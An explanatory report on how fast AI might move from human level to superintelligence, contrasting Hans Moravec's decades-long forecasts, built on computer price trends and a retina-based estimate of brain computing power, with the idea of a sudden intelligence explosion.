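# Moravec's gradual path to superintelligence and the sudden intelligence explosion

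## What gradual and sudden mean in this debate

Many researchers expect artificial intelligence (AI) to match people at intellectual work one day and then surpass them, but they disagree about how long the transition from human level to far beyond it will take. Some expect decades, with machines pulling ahead step by step while laws and working lives adjust, and others expect months or even days. Writers on AI call this transition the takeoff, and they debate its length using overlapping terms: soft and hard, slow and fast, smooth and sharp.

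Hans Moravec, an Austrian-born Canadian roboticist, is one of the best-known forecasters of a gradual path to superintelligence. He earned his doctorate at Stanford in 1980 with work on the Stanford Cart, a wheeled robot that used a television camera and a large remote computer to steer around obstacles. In *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind* (2000), Moravec recalled that the Cart took five hours to cover 30 metres. He joined the new Robotics Institute at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh the same year he finished his doctorate, and later wrote *Mind Children* (1988) and *Robot: Mere Machine to Transcendent Mind* (1999) for general readers. A 1988 Kirkus review quotes the opening forecast of *Mind Children*, that "robots with human intelligence will be common within fifty years".

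In Moravec's account, robot minds retrace the evolution of animal minds, but millions of times faster. The first robots are roughly as intelligent as reptiles. Later generations learn like mammals, then model their world like primates, and finally reason like people. *The Age of Robots* (Moravec, 1993) spreads these four generations over 2000 to 2040. Each generation takes over more work, and society adapts along the way.

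The opposing idea of an intelligence explosion goes back to the statistician I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that a machine better than people at designing machines would design an even better one, and so on. Those who expect a sudden takeoff think this process could take machines from human level to far beyond it in months or less, too quickly for institutions to respond.

Both accounts rely on definitions of human-level AI and superintelligence. Human-level AI is a machine that can do nearly all the intellectual work a competent human can do. Superintelligence is a machine far better than the best humans in nearly every intellectual field. Forecasters often define human-level AI differently, and the choice of definition matters a good deal. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026)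 compare two answers from a 2023 survey of AI researchers. The median respondent expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2047, but expected the full automation of labour only by 2116. The expected dates have moved much closer since then, but the 69-year gap still shows why readers should check what each forecast covers before comparing two of them.

Good's process, in which each better AI system helps build the next, is called recursive self-improvement. An intelligence explosion is runaway growth in machine intelligence driven by that process. Gradualists can accept recursive self-improvement too, and Moravec did from the start. In *Mind Children*, he expected machines one day to "handle their own maintenance, reproduction, and self-improvement without help". The fourth-generation robots he described in 1993 design their own successors.

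Recursive self-improvement does not determine how fast a takeoff would be. According to the explanatory site AISafety.info, self-improvement could begin gradually, and a hard takeoff could happen without it if people's ordinary work on AI produced a large enough leap. Bottlenecks may also delay each round of self-improvement. A bottleneck is an input, such as chips, experiments or human approval, that limits progress however fast the other inputs grow.

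### Four questions that writers run together

The timeline is the time from now until human-level AI exists, and the takeoff is the time from then until superintelligence. A forecast of only the date of superintelligence doesn't specify how long each period will last. For example, Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, argued for expecting superhuman AI within the first third of the twenty-first century. One could accept that date and believe in either a gradual or a sudden takeoff.

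The date in a forecast can also change while the rest of the forecast stays the same. In *Interview with Hans Moravec* (1998), the interviewer pointed out that human-level robots had been forty years away in 1988 and were still forty years away. If so, Moravec had pushed back their arrival by a decade without saying anything new about what would follow it.

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, also separates timelines from takeoff speeds. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* quotes him placing the two in a two-by-two grid and calling a short timeline with a slow takeoff the safest combination. Altman does think the timeline affects the takeoff, because a long wait may build up a hardware overhang, meaning computing power already in place that a new algorithm could use at once, causing a jump in ability. Even if he is right, a forecast still needs one number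 for the timeline and another for the takeoff speed.

Progress is continuous when it makes no large leaps over the earlier trend, and discontinuous when it does. *Takeoff*, a textbook chapter from the French AI safety centre CeSIA, treats continuity as a measure of surprise and speed as a measure of how soon machines become superintelligent. Its historical examples are nuclear weapons, which brought a jump in explosive power, and computer processors, which improved along a fairly steady trend. Speed and continuity can combine in any way. A takeoff might last thirty years and consist of three abrupt leaps with long plateaus between them, or it might follow a smooth curve and finish within months.

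*Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, compares smooth but rapid progress to the face of Mount Everest, which has no sudden jumps in height but is still too steep for anyone to want to ski down. The essay discusses a model by the researcher Tom Davidson, who estimated about three years between AI that can do 20 per cent of human jobs, weighted by economic value, and AI that can do all of them, then at most another year to significantly superhuman AI. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* applies the distinction to the history of the field. It argues that people worried about AI became less confident that there would be a sudden jump, and that outsiders mistook this for a change in their basic assumptions.

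The debate is also about who or what takes off. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, and the economist Robin Hanson both expected very fast change eventually. Yudkowsky expected it inside a single project whose system improved itself past everyone else's, while Hanson expected many firms and machines to advance together. The textbook chapter calls these outcomes unipolar and multipolar. A quick takeoff makes a single leader more likely because rivals have less time to catch up, but a whole economy can also accelerate sharply, and one laboratory can keep its lead through a slow takeoff.

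### What counts as slow

In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom classified takeoffs by how long they take, starting from human-level AI. According to AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling*, he calls a takeoff fast if it takes minutes to days, moderate if it takes months or years, and slow if it takes decades or centuries. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading guide to the book, describes an intermediate point that Bostrom calls the crossover, after which most of the input to further improvement comes from the AI itself.

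Other writers use Bostrom's terms but set different time boundaries. The takeoff entry on LessWrong, the online forum where much of this debate took place, calls a takeoff hard if it lasts months and soft if it lasts years. The CeSIA chapter calls a takeoff that lasts months slow.

| Source of the definition | Slow or soft | Fast or hard |
|---|---|---|
| Bostrom, *Superintelligence* | decades or centuries | minutes to days |
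| LessWrong | years or decades | minutes, days or months |
| *Takeoff* | months or years | days or hours |

A six-month takeoff is therefore moderate, hard or slow, depending on the definition. The length of a takeoff also depends on where one starts counting. In Davidson's model, it takes about four years from the 20 per cent mark but no more than one year from human level. This report counts from human level, and uses "gradual" for a takeoff that lasts decades and "sudden" for one that lasts months or less. A five-year takeoff is neither, so it is best described by its length.

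Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed a different test in 2018. He calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over a four-year interval that ends before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. Likewise, an eight-year doubling should come before a two-year doubling. He measures economic growth rather than the machines themselves because he expects weaker AI to transform the world before the strongest systems exist. An economy that doubles in four years grows by about 19 per cent a year. At 3 per cent, which is closer to recent growth, doubling takes about 23 years.

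By this test, growth in world output has nearly always been gradual, even during the Industrial Revolution. AI Impacts searched estimates of past world output for doublings that were not preceded by another doubling taking at most four times as long. It found two: one between 4000 and 3000 BC and, based on sparser records, one between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around the beginnings of agriculture.

A takeoff can be slow in Christiano's sense and still take only a few years. Suppose each doubling of the world economy took half as long as the one before, starting with eight years, then four, two, one and half a year. This would count as slow, since the four-year doubling ends two years before the one-year doubling begins. But the series 8 + 4 + 2 + 1 + ½ + … adds up to only 16. Mathematically, growth would rise from 9 per cent a year to beyond any limit within sixteen years, and everything after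 the four-year doubling would fit into the last four. Physical limits would stop this acceleration at some point. Still, if human-level AI arrived at the end of the four-year doubling, the takeoff would last at most four years, which is moderate by Bostrom's definition and much too short to be slow.

The test can also class smooth progress as fast. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* argues that AI could improve steadily for years but barely affect world output until just before it transformed everything. In a reply to that post, Christiano supposes that AI does the same work as people, so their outputs add, and that human output stays at 100 while AI output triples every year. When AI output reaches 100, the total is 200. A year later it is 400, which is the first one-year doubling. Four years before that doubling began, AI output was a little over 1 and the total was about 101. Output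 therefore almost doubled in those four years, and some ordinary growth in human output would complete the doubling within that period.

So tripling each year is roughly the boundary. If AI output grows tenfold a year instead, the first one-year doubling starts when AI output is only 12.5, and the economy has barely grown in the four years before. That takeoff is fast by the test, even though output never jumps suddenly. In the same reply, Christiano raised his probability of a fast takeoff in this sense from an earlier 30 per cent to between 40 and 50 per cent, with most of that probability close to the boundary.

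The word "slow" has misled even insiders. In *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”*, the forum writer Raemon admits he long assumed that a slow takeoff was one that took more calendar time. He suspects that a smooth takeoff would on average take less time than a sharp one, because AI would speed up AI research from early on rather than only near the end. He acknowledges that this is a guess about tendencies.

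### Three invented cases

If human-level AI arrives in forty years and superintelligence follows one month later, the timeline is long but the takeoff is sudden. A month is at the short end of Bostrom's moderate range, but it counts as a hard takeoff under LessWrong's definition. Under Christiano's test, the answer depends on what happens during the forty years. The takeoff is fast if the economy grows at 3 per cent a year throughout and then explodes, but the same takeoff is slow if weaker AI has already doubled world output in four years. Progress may or may not have jumped, since a month is long enough for a steep but continuous climb.

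Now suppose machines take five years to reach human level and thirty more to reach superintelligence. This is a short timeline with a gradual takeoff, slow by Bostrom's bands and soft by LessWrong's. It would probably pass Christiano's test, because human-level machines would have three decades to raise output before anything stronger exists. It could still fail if, for instance, the law kept machines out of most jobs for twenty-nine years and then let them all in. Superintelligence arrives after thirty-five years, five years earlier than in the case with the sudden takeoff. Someone who compared only the arrival dates would wrongly conclude that the gradual takeoff gives society less time to adapt once human-level machines exist.

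In the last case, machine ability, on some agreed scale, follows a smooth curve from human level onward and doubles every three weeks. That is seventeen doublings in a year, a factor of more than 130,000. If superintelligence is ten doublings above human level, it arrives in thirty weeks. Progress is continuous and the takeoff is sudden. If output rose in step with ability, the takeoff would also be fast by Christiano's test, unless earlier AI had already caused output to double over four years. The timeline could be anything, because the curve starts at human level. Continuous progress can also break from the earlier trend. If ability had been doubling once a year until that point, the curve would have no gap, but within a few months it would be far above any forecast based on the earlier years.

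The first of these cases is the most relevant to Moravec. In *Power and Presence*, Moravec (1998) wrote, "The arrival of intelligent machines is paced by the growth of computing power". If computing power doubles every year or two, one can estimate that these machines are decades away, but it does not follow that they will keep improving at the same pace once they do the research themselves.

Moravec's own dates suggest that he expected machine progress to speed up. His 1999 article *Rise of the Robots* predicted robots with human intellectual abilities in 2040 and robots surpassing people "well before 2050". By 2050, about a decade after matching people, robot scientists would have produced most scientific knowledge. His 1993 essay describes a slower path. Superhuman machines run companies under human law around the middle of the century, and what he calls "freely compounding superintelligence"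 grows only in space, which the essay places under the heading 2100 and beyond.

Later writers have placed Moravec on both sides of the debate. LessWrong lists him among those who preferred a soft takeoff because they thought it safer and easier to engineer, but that preference is compatible with any forecast. *Why early singularities are softer* (2010), a blog post by the researcher Anders Sandberg, lists him among those who reason from cheap hardware to human-level AI and from there to an intelligence explosion. His dates partly support both readings. The stage he consistently spread over decades was the climb to human level.

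## Why Moravec expected decades

Moravec based his forecast of decades on the price of computers. He believed that a computer can do whatever a brain does, that the ability of machines depends mostly on how much computing power their builders can afford, and that this power gets exponentially cheaper. Together, these claims imply that one can predict the growth of machine ability from the trend in computer prices. To forecast a date, he then had only to estimate how much computing power it takes to match a human brain and how long it will be before affordable computers provide it.

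In *Rise of the Robots*, Moravec reduced the claim about brains to two propositions, that biological structure and behaviour arise entirely from physical law and that a computer can simulate physical law. He thought the evidence favoured both. He said he would be proved wrong if robots someday had enough computing power to match a whole brain but still could not manage some animal or human skill, because brains would then have an ability that computers lack.

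The claim that ability follows computing power was older and more controversial. In *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE*, written while he was a graduate student, Moravec (1976) compared AI research with early aviation. Inventors with weak engines struggled to get off the ground, but with enough power "a shingle will fly". He thought AI researchers were in the same position, with computers about a million times too slow, and so spent their time looking for shortcuts that might not exist.

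John McCarthy, a founder of AI and Moravec's adviser at Stanford, replied the same month in *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE"* (1976). He saw no guarantee that the ideas of the time would produce human-level intelligence even with a billion times the computing power, a thousand times more than Moravec asked for. He suspected that existing computers could reach it if programmed well enough, but allowed that the shortest path might include Moravec's millionfold increase. In his 2000 essay *ripples and puddles*, Moravec conceded that existing hardware might seem sufficient for reasoning, but he found the idea preposterous for sensing, because eyes and ears take in megabytes of raw data every second.

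Moravec's best evidence came from thirty years of robot vision, which he reviewed in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998). Programs could follow a white line at 1 MIPS (a million instructions per second), complicated grey patches at 10 MIPS, and roads at 100 MIPS. Text recognition had improved similarly. In the late 1980s, programmers using 10-MIPS computers described the parts of letters by hand. Once computers passed 100 MIPS, programs could learn unusual typefaces from examples.

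Moravec also used computing power to explain why AI had disappointed for so long. General computing power grew a hundred thousandfold between 1960 and 1990, but the power available to a typical AI program stayed near 1 MIPS, which he estimated was about the level of an insect. In *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, he listed what AI groups could afford: $10 million supercomputers in the mid-1960s, $1 million machines in the 1970s, $100,000 minicomputers in the early 1980s and $10,000 workstations a few years later. Spending per machine fell as fast as prices, so researchers kept buying the same 1 MIPS. After 1990, spending per machine stopped falling, power began to double every year, and robots were soon driving themselves across the country. Computer chess, which still had access to large machines, improved throughout.

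The pattern fits his claim, but better methods and more data arrived in the same years as the added computing power, so one stall and one recovery are not enough to separate their effects.

### Measuring a brain by its retina

To compare computers with brains, Moravec needed to estimate how many computer instructions it takes to do the work of a given amount of nerve tissue. He based his estimate on the retina, the tissue at the back of the eye. Biologists understand its circuits fairly well, and roboticists had written programs that do similar work.

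The 1999 version of the estimate begins with what the retina does. Its circuitry looks for edges and motion in about a million small regions of the image, and it does so about ten times a second in each. That makes 10 million detections a second. Moravec knew from his own vision programs that one detection takes at least 100 instructions, even in efficient code:

10 million detections per second × 100 instructions = 1 billion instructions per second = 1,000 MIPS

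The brain weighs about 1,500 grams, 75,000 times as much as the retina's circuitry, which weighs about 0.02 gram. Scaling up by that ratio gives 75 million MIPS for the brain, which Moravec rounded to 100 million MIPS, or 100 trillion instructions per second. The calculation assumes that a gram of brain does as much useful computing as a gram of retina, and that detecting edges and motion is most of what the retina does. In his 2000 essay on robot evolution, Moravec called it "a risky extrapolation that must serve until something better emerges".

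Moravec had already changed his estimate of the brain's computing power twice. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) recalled that in the 1970s he compared switching operations in brains and computers and got about one trillion operations per second. In the mid-1980s he started from an estimate for the retina instead, scaled it up to the whole brain by number of neurons, and got 10 trillion. Moravec (1991) still used that number in *The Universal Robot*, where he equated it with ten thousand Cray 2 supercomputers. He later scaled up by volume, because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina, and the total rose to 100 trillion. His estimate for the retina stayed at a billion operations per second.

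The computer scientist Ralph Merkle used the same method in *Brain limits*. He estimated that the retina performs 10 billion simple additions per second, ten times Moravec's figure. He then scaled up by neuron count, which gave a factor of only 100 to 10,000, and arrived at 1 to 100 trillion operations per second for the brain. The two estimates overlap partly because Merkle's higher figure for the retina offsets his smaller scaling factor.

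Moravec also checked his estimate of the brain's computing power against chess. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined 200 million positions a second. An ordinary computer needs about 16,000 instructions per position, so at chess Deep Blue matched an ordinary computer running at about 3 million MIPS, a thirtieth of his estimate for the brain. Moravec found it plausible that Kasparov could apply his brainpower to chess with an efficiency of one thirtieth. But nobody had measured that efficiency, and one three-hundredth might have sounded plausible too if the brain estimate had been ten times higher.

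Carlsmith (2020) reviewed the question more thoroughly in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, consulting more than thirty experts and comparing several methods. He found it plausible that somewhere between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ arithmetic operations per second would be enough, and thought 10¹⁵ more likely than not to suffice. Moravec's 10¹⁴ lies inside that range if one treats an instruction and an arithmetic operation as roughly equal. Carlsmith gave retina-based estimates less weight, because the retina differs from the rest of the brain and its full function may take more computing than Moravec assumed. His shorter summary, *new report on how much computational power it takes to match*, gives factors of a thousand to a million for scaling from the retina to the whole brain, depending on whether one compares mass, volume, neurons, synapses or energy use. Applied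 to Moravec's 1,000 MIPS for the retina, these factors give 1 million to 1 billion MIPS for the brain.

This uncertainty has a limited effect on the predicted date if computing power doubles at regular intervals. A tenfold error in the target shifts the date by 3.3 doublings, which is between three and seven years at the rates Moravec considered. The thousandfold spread between the lowest and highest scaling factors amounts to ten doublings, or ten to twenty years. Even a large error in the target would therefore not change the forecast from decades to months or centuries.

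Training is a bigger problem for the forecast. Carlsmith points out that a machine-learning system needs far more computing to learn a task than to perform it. One image-recognition network took about 10¹⁰ operations to classify a picture but about 10¹⁹ to train, a billion times as many. Moravec anticipated part of this in 1998. He imagined factory supercomputers, perhaps a thousand times as powerful as a robot's own computer, working through large training sets so that engineers could copy the results into every robot. A factor of a thousand is another ten doublings, but a manufacturer only has to train the system once, so it could pay for the extra computing right away instead of waiting for prices to fall.

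### From a millionfold gap to a date

The price chart in the 1998 paper covers 150 machines, from the mechanical calculators of 1900 to the computers of 1997, and plots how much computing $1,000 would buy. The amount grew a thousandfold between 1900 and 1940, doubling every four years, then a millionfold between 1940 and 1980, doubling every two years. The doubling time fell to 18 months in the 1980s and to about a year in the 1990s. Calling this growth exponential is a simplification, because the rate of growth was itself rising.

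Moravec knew that many engineers expected the trend to end. Similar warnings had appeared in the mid-1970s, when the finest details on a chip were approaching 3 micrometres and designers worried about heat, stray atoms and the wavelength of the light used to shape the circuits. The industry solved those problems, and progress sped up. By 1996 the details had shrunk towards 0.1 micrometre, a new factory cost nearly a billion dollars, and the warnings had returned. Moravec replied that laboratories already had successor technologies and that the industry would pay to develop them once it needed them. The industry's earlier success is some reason to expect this, but doesn't guarantee it.

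In 1999 Moravec estimated that a human brain had at least a million times the computing power of a typical personal computer. Closing a millionfold gap takes about twenty doublings (2²⁰ = 1,048,576), so the wait depends only on how long each doubling takes.

| Doubling time | Time for 20 doublings | Date, counting from 1999 |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 20 years | 2019 |
| 18 months | 30 years | 2029 |
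| 24 months | 40 years | 2039 |

Moravec's answer was "about 30 or 40 years" at "the present pace", but the pace he had just described, one doubling a year, would close the gap in twenty. His range fits the slower rates of the 1980s and earlier. In the 2000 essay he estimated that closing the same gap would take two or three decades, and in the 1998 paper he expected home computers to reach 100 million MIPS before 2030. He may have been leaving room for a slowdown, but he didn't say so. He also overestimated the gap. The 1999 article mentions a $1,600 laptop with more than 500 MIPS, which would have needed at most 200,000 times more power, or fewer than eighteen doublings.

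Moravec's predicted date stayed about the same even when his assumptions changed. In the mid-1980s he expected a $10,000 computer to reach 10 trillion operations per second by about 2020 or 2030. By the late 1990s his target was 100 trillion operations per second for $1,000, which required almost seven more doublings in computing power per dollar, but he still expected it by about 2030. Prices had fallen faster during the 1990s, which made up the difference.

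The date depended much more on how much he thought people would spend. Moravec (1976), in *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (revised in 1978), began from the same millionfold gap but expected to close it in about ten years. He treated a million small computers, at $1,000 each, as equal to a brain. A million dollars bought a thousand of them. He expected prices to fall a hundredfold in five years and tenfold in the next five, so a million dollars would buy the equivalent of a million machines after a decade. Around that time he also imagined an effort on the scale of the Apollo moon programme, costing a few billion dollars.

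No such project came, and by 1998 he no longer counted on one. The largest supercomputers could already do a few million MIPS, and he expected their successors to pass 100 million within a decade. But they cost tens of millions of dollars, and he saw no point in using one to imitate a person "when millions of inexpensive original-model humans are available". A humanlike machine would make economic sense only when its computer cost about $1,000. Much of the wait he forecast was therefore for computers to become cheap, long after someone could have built one powerful enough.

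### The 1998 exchange

The *Journal of Transhumanism*, later renamed the *Journal of Evolution and Technology*, published the 1998 paper with readers' comments and Moravec's replies. The most persistent critic was Robin Hanson, who would debate takeoff speeds with Yudkowsky in 2008. In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, Hanson (1998) suspected that Moravec had picked his examples from the wrong fields. Chess, image analysis, and speech and handwriting recognition had improved as computers got faster, but many AI researchers had avoided those fields because they seemed to depend on computing power. These researchers had chosen problems where they thought progress was limited by how much a program knew. If they were right, faster computers would do little to help solve those problems.

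Moravec replied that the early AI researchers had made a "giant mistake" by trying to copy only the conscious surface of thought. He thought most human intelligence is unconscious and needs both trillions of operations per second and terabytes of accumulated knowledge. Hanson asked whether the gathering of knowledge would keep pace with faster hardware. Moravec never quite answered, but he agreed that larger AI systems would need much more experimentation and data than anyone had yet collected, and he hoped that a commercial robot industry would supply them. Robots have to deal with the physical world directly, so their makers can't leave the hard parts to a human user.

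Moravec had another reason to think trial and error would be enough. Evolution produced human intelligence in at most about 10¹⁸ "survival experiments", including failures, and engineers had already repeated much of that work. This makes the task finite, but it doesn't mean faster computers will speed up the experiments. Some, such as testing how a robot does in a real kitchen, have to run in real time.

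Wlodzislaw Duch, who worked on computational intelligence, thought a machine needed the right structure as well as speed. He cited Japan's fifth-generation computer project, which had promised enormous numbers of logical inferences per second but had achieved little. Moravec answered that nobody expects a mouse to think like a person, though a human brain is only about a thousand times as large as a mouse's, and AI programs had been running on computers that he considered a hundred million times too weak.

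Anders Sandberg, who later wrote on soft singularities, questioned Moravec's use of the retina to estimate the brain's computing power. In the *Peer Commentary*, he described the retina as flat, highly optimised and fairly uniform, whereas the cortex is a dense three-dimensional network that might compute much more. He also pointed out that the brain has only 1,000 to 10,000 times as many neurons as the retina. That would make Moravec's figure ten to a hundred times too high, although Sandberg wrote "too small", apparently by mistake. His own rough estimate, based on signals between groups of cortical neurons, was 10 billion MIPS, a hundred times higher than Moravec's.

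Moravec accepted that the retina was atypical and said he would use another structure if he had a convincing comparison for one. But he defended scaling by volume. He argued that two small neurons use about as much of the body's resources as one neuron twice the size, so evolution should favour the most computing per unit of volume, however many cells that takes. He could not tell whether his estimate was too high, because the retina might be unusually efficient given that vision is vital and the tissue has to be thin, or too low, because the need for transparency might have limited the retina's efficiency. Even if Sandberg's figure of 10 billion MIPS were right, the hardware would arrive less than seven years later, assuming computing power doubled every year.

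Sandberg also tried to fit a hyperbola to the price data. This kind of hyperbola rises to infinity at a definite date, so a good fit would have suggested a sudden future explosion in computing power. He found that the growth was faster than exponential but not hyperbolic.

### What more money would buy

Hanson's other objection led Moravec to write down a model. If progress depends on the power of each researcher's computer, Hanson asked, why not fire most researchers and give supercomputers to the rest? Moravec first replied that giving 1 per cent of AI sites the equipment of the other 99 per cent would multiply their computing power by a hundred and put them about seven years ahead, but would probably cost the field 90 per cent of its funding. Hanson answered that the trade would still be worthwhile by Moravec's reasoning, because a tenth of the money shared among a hundredth of the researchers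 leaves each of them with ten times as much.

A few days later Moravec set out the assumptions. He assumed that a researcher costs $100,000 a year and that a baseline computer with support costs the same, so 1,000 researchers on baseline computers cost $200 million a year. In year 1 the baseline computer delivers 100 MIPS. Computing power is proportional to spending, and its price halves every year. Human-level AI needs 100 million MIPS, a million times the year 1 figure, so it arrives after twenty doublings, in year 20.

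The other cases divide the same computer budget among fewer people. If each researcher has *s* times the baseline computing power, human-level AI arrives in about year 20 − log₂ *s*.

| Researchers | Computing power per researcher | Moravec's date | Date if the saved salaries also buy computers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | baseline | year 20 | year 20 |
| 500 | 2 times | year 19 | year 18.4 |
| 125 | 8 times | year 17 | year 16.1 |
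| 10 | 100 times | year 14 | year 12.4 |

The last column is not Moravec's. He wrote of using the money saved by dismissing researchers to buy computers, but in his calculations he redistributed only the hardware budget. Spending the salaries on computers as well would save another year or so.

All these dates hold only if so few people can do the work, and Moravec doubted that ten could. He wrote that many discoveries depend on luck, and "luck depends on having enough lottery tickets". Hanson replied that the model was incomplete without a production function, a formula for how many successful experiments a given number of researchers can complete with a given amount of computing power. He added that if extra researchers never got in one another's way, the best plan would be to stop research immediately and hire millions of people on the day the hardware became cheap enough.

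Economists have since tried to estimate such a function. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, collected figures on staff, wages and computing at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They used these to estimate the elasticity of substitution, which measures how far companies replaced researchers with computing as computing became cheaper relative to wages. If the elasticity is above 1, more of one input can largely make up for a shortage of the other, while if it is near 0, both have to grow together.

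When they counted raw computing power, they got 2.58, which means plenty of good researchers could make up for scarce computers. When they counted how many experiments a company could run at the scale of its largest models instead, they got −0.10, effectively zero, which means extra researchers would achieve almost nothing without more experiments. The second result is closer to Moravec's view that computing sets the pace. But both results rest on 27 observations and on the assumption that each company's research computing was always a third of its training computing. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) still leaves the role of computing for experiments to future research, so Hanson's question remains open.

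Moravec used the model to show that firing researchers was a bad idea. His assumptions also imply how much time larger budgets would save without firing anyone, though he did not draw this inference himself. A tenfold rise in computer spending per researcher saves log₂ 10, or about 3.3, years, which hardly changes a twenty-year forecast. A hundredfold rise saves 6.6 years. A ten-thousandfold rise saves about 13.3 years and brings human-level AI forward from year 20 to between years 6 and 7.

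A surge of investment can therefore speed up progress that looks gradual. Suppose spending per researcher rises ten-thousandfold within the first three years. Over those years, falling prices alone would increase each researcher's computing power eightfold, from 100 to 800 MIPS. With the extra money, each researcher has 8 million MIPS, more than the 5 million Moravec assigned to robots with monkeylike minds. At constant spending, reaching that level would take sixteen years. A government or company that planned around falling prices alone would have expected to have most of those sixteen years to prepare.

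The extra spending would come to $1 billion per researcher per year. Such an increase could happen only once, because no budget can keep growing ten-thousandfold, and progress would then return to one doubling a year. Money may also buy less than the model assumes. In 1992 Moravec tried to run a robot-mapping program on a Connection Machine, an expensive computer with 4,096 small processors, and never got more than about 40 MIPS out of it, compared with 20 from the workstation on his desk.

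The history of AI budgets offers some support for the inference. Between the mid-1960s and the late 1980s, the price of the machines that AI groups could afford fell from $10 million to $10,000. That thousandfold cut equals about ten doublings of computing power, or nearly twenty years of progress at the rates of the time. If falling budgets could delay AI by that long, a comparable rise in spending might bring it forward by a similar number of years.

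Moravec did consider a deliberate surge in spending. David Villa, another commenter, suggested that if $20 million bought a machine close to human level, $30 or $40 million might buy one beyond it, which could then improve itself. Moravec thought it would cost at least hundreds of millions and that nobody with the money saw a need. He preferred to work patiently towards AI "around 2020" instead of campaigning for a crash programme that might bring it a few years sooner. In the same reply, however, he hoped that mass-market robots would attract private investment "dwarfing any government program". His model holds spending constant, so it does not account for this growth in investment.

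Such a boom could shorten either the timeline or the takeoff, depending on when it happens. If investors spend heavily before machines reach human level, those machines arrive sooner, but less money is left to speed up what follows. If a small project reaches human level first, the boom comes afterwards. Human-level AI could then get ten thousand times as much computing power as fast as factories can build the computers, whereas falling prices alone would take thirteen years to provide it. How much more able this would make the AI depends on whether ability keeps rising with computing power beyond the human level.

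The model also leaves out research by the machines. It assumes that computing power doubles once a year, whether the best AI resembles an insect or a scientist. Yet in his 1976 essay Moravec expected early AI programs to be "busily contributing to their own improvement", with each gain speeding up the next. If they did, progress would be faster than the price chart implies in the last years before year 20, and faster still after that.

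## Four generations of robots and the handover of work

Cheap computers would give robot makers enough computing power to match a brain, but they would still need software. Moravec expected companies to develop it in stages and to sell a useful machine at each stage. He called these machines universal robots, meaning mass-produced, general-purpose robots that run different programs for different jobs. *Superhumanism*, Charles Platt's 1995 interview with Moravec for *Wired*, compares them to a games console. The robot changes a car's oil with one cartridge and patrols the garden for intruders with another.

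Moravec began with movement and perception because he thought they were the hard part. In his 1993 essay, he recalled that the reasoning programs of the 1960s did about as well as college freshmen, while robots with cameras and arms took hours to find and pick up a few blocks. He argued that animals have been seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, whereas abstract reasoning is perhaps less than 100,000 years old, so people are not very good at it. Reasoning therefore comes last in his sequence, when robots can supply it with a usable description of the world.

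| Generation | New ability | Dates (1993) | MIPS (1993) | MIPS (1999) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | moving around and handling objects | 2000–2010 | 1,000 (reptile) | 5,000 (lizard) |
| Second | learning by reward | 2010–2020 | 30,000 (mammal) | 100,000 (mouse) |
| Third | rehearsing in simulation | 2020–2030 | 1,000,000 (primate) | 5,000,000 (monkey) |
| Fourth | reasoning | 2030–2040 | 3,000,000 (human) | 100,000,000 (human) |

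The 3 million MIPS for the fourth generation is probably a misprint for 30 million, the figure Moravec (1994) gave a year later, with the same dates, in *Robots Inherit Human Minds*. With 30 million, each generation has about thirty times the computing power of the one before. At the time, Moravec assumed that computing improved a thousandfold every twenty years, or about thirtyfold every ten, which is why his generations last a decade. At one doubling a year, the rate he later reported for the 1990s, a thirtyfold improvement would take only five years. In 1999 he raised all the computing figures but still expected the first generation by 2010 and the fourth by 2040.

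### One cramped kitchen

Moravec illustrated the difference between the first two generations with a robot that can't complete a key step of its work because part of the kitchen is too small. He thought a first-generation robot would have the brainpower of a reptile and "the personality of a washing machine". It can map the room, find objects on the counter and plan how to move its arm, but it handles only the situations its programmers foresaw. If it gets stuck, the owner can give up on the task, rearrange the kitchen or get different software.

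A second-generation robot has several ways of doing each step, such as grasping a handle from above or from below. Separate programs, which Moravec called conditioning modules, reward it for finishing quickly and punish it for hitting or breaking something. In the cramped kitchen it fails several times, but each failure makes it less likely to repeat the same movement, and it probably finds one that works. The owner might also train it like a circus animal, by saying "good!" and "bad!". The robot does all of this learning in the real kitchen, so it has to physically make each mistake before it can learn from it.

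Moravec took the example no further, but his descriptions of later robots suggest how it would continue. A third-generation robot recognises the cupboard, the counter and the bowl, and has a model of how each behaves. It can practise the awkward movement many times in simulation and then probably succeed at its first physical attempt. By running the simulation slightly ahead of real time, it can also stop itself before it knocks something over. If the owner demonstrates the job, it can imitate them. It can also simulate people. In *Rise of the Robots*, Moravec imagined such a robot explaining that it had put candles on the table because its owner likes candlelit dinners.

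A fourth-generation robot needs only the goal. If asked to have dinner ready by seven, it might work out that the dining table has more room, write a program for working there, and test it in simulation. In Moravec's own example, someone mentions that the bath is running, and the robot simulates the overflow and goes to turn off the tap. He thought people could eventually give these robots goals as general as "earn a living" or "make a smarter robot".

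### From the factory into the robot

In Moravec's account, each new generation of robots can do for itself work that human-supervised supercomputers at the factory did for the previous generation.

The first robots contain modules for recognising and grasping particular objects. Factory supercomputers with about 100,000 MIPS develop these modules through learning programs, and the robots carry only the finished results. Ten years later, robots have 30,000 MIPS and do some of the learning on board. By then the factory computers have reached 3 million MIPS and simulate robots at work to find out which sets of conditioning modules produce good behaviour. The third generation, with 1 million MIPS, carries its own simulator.

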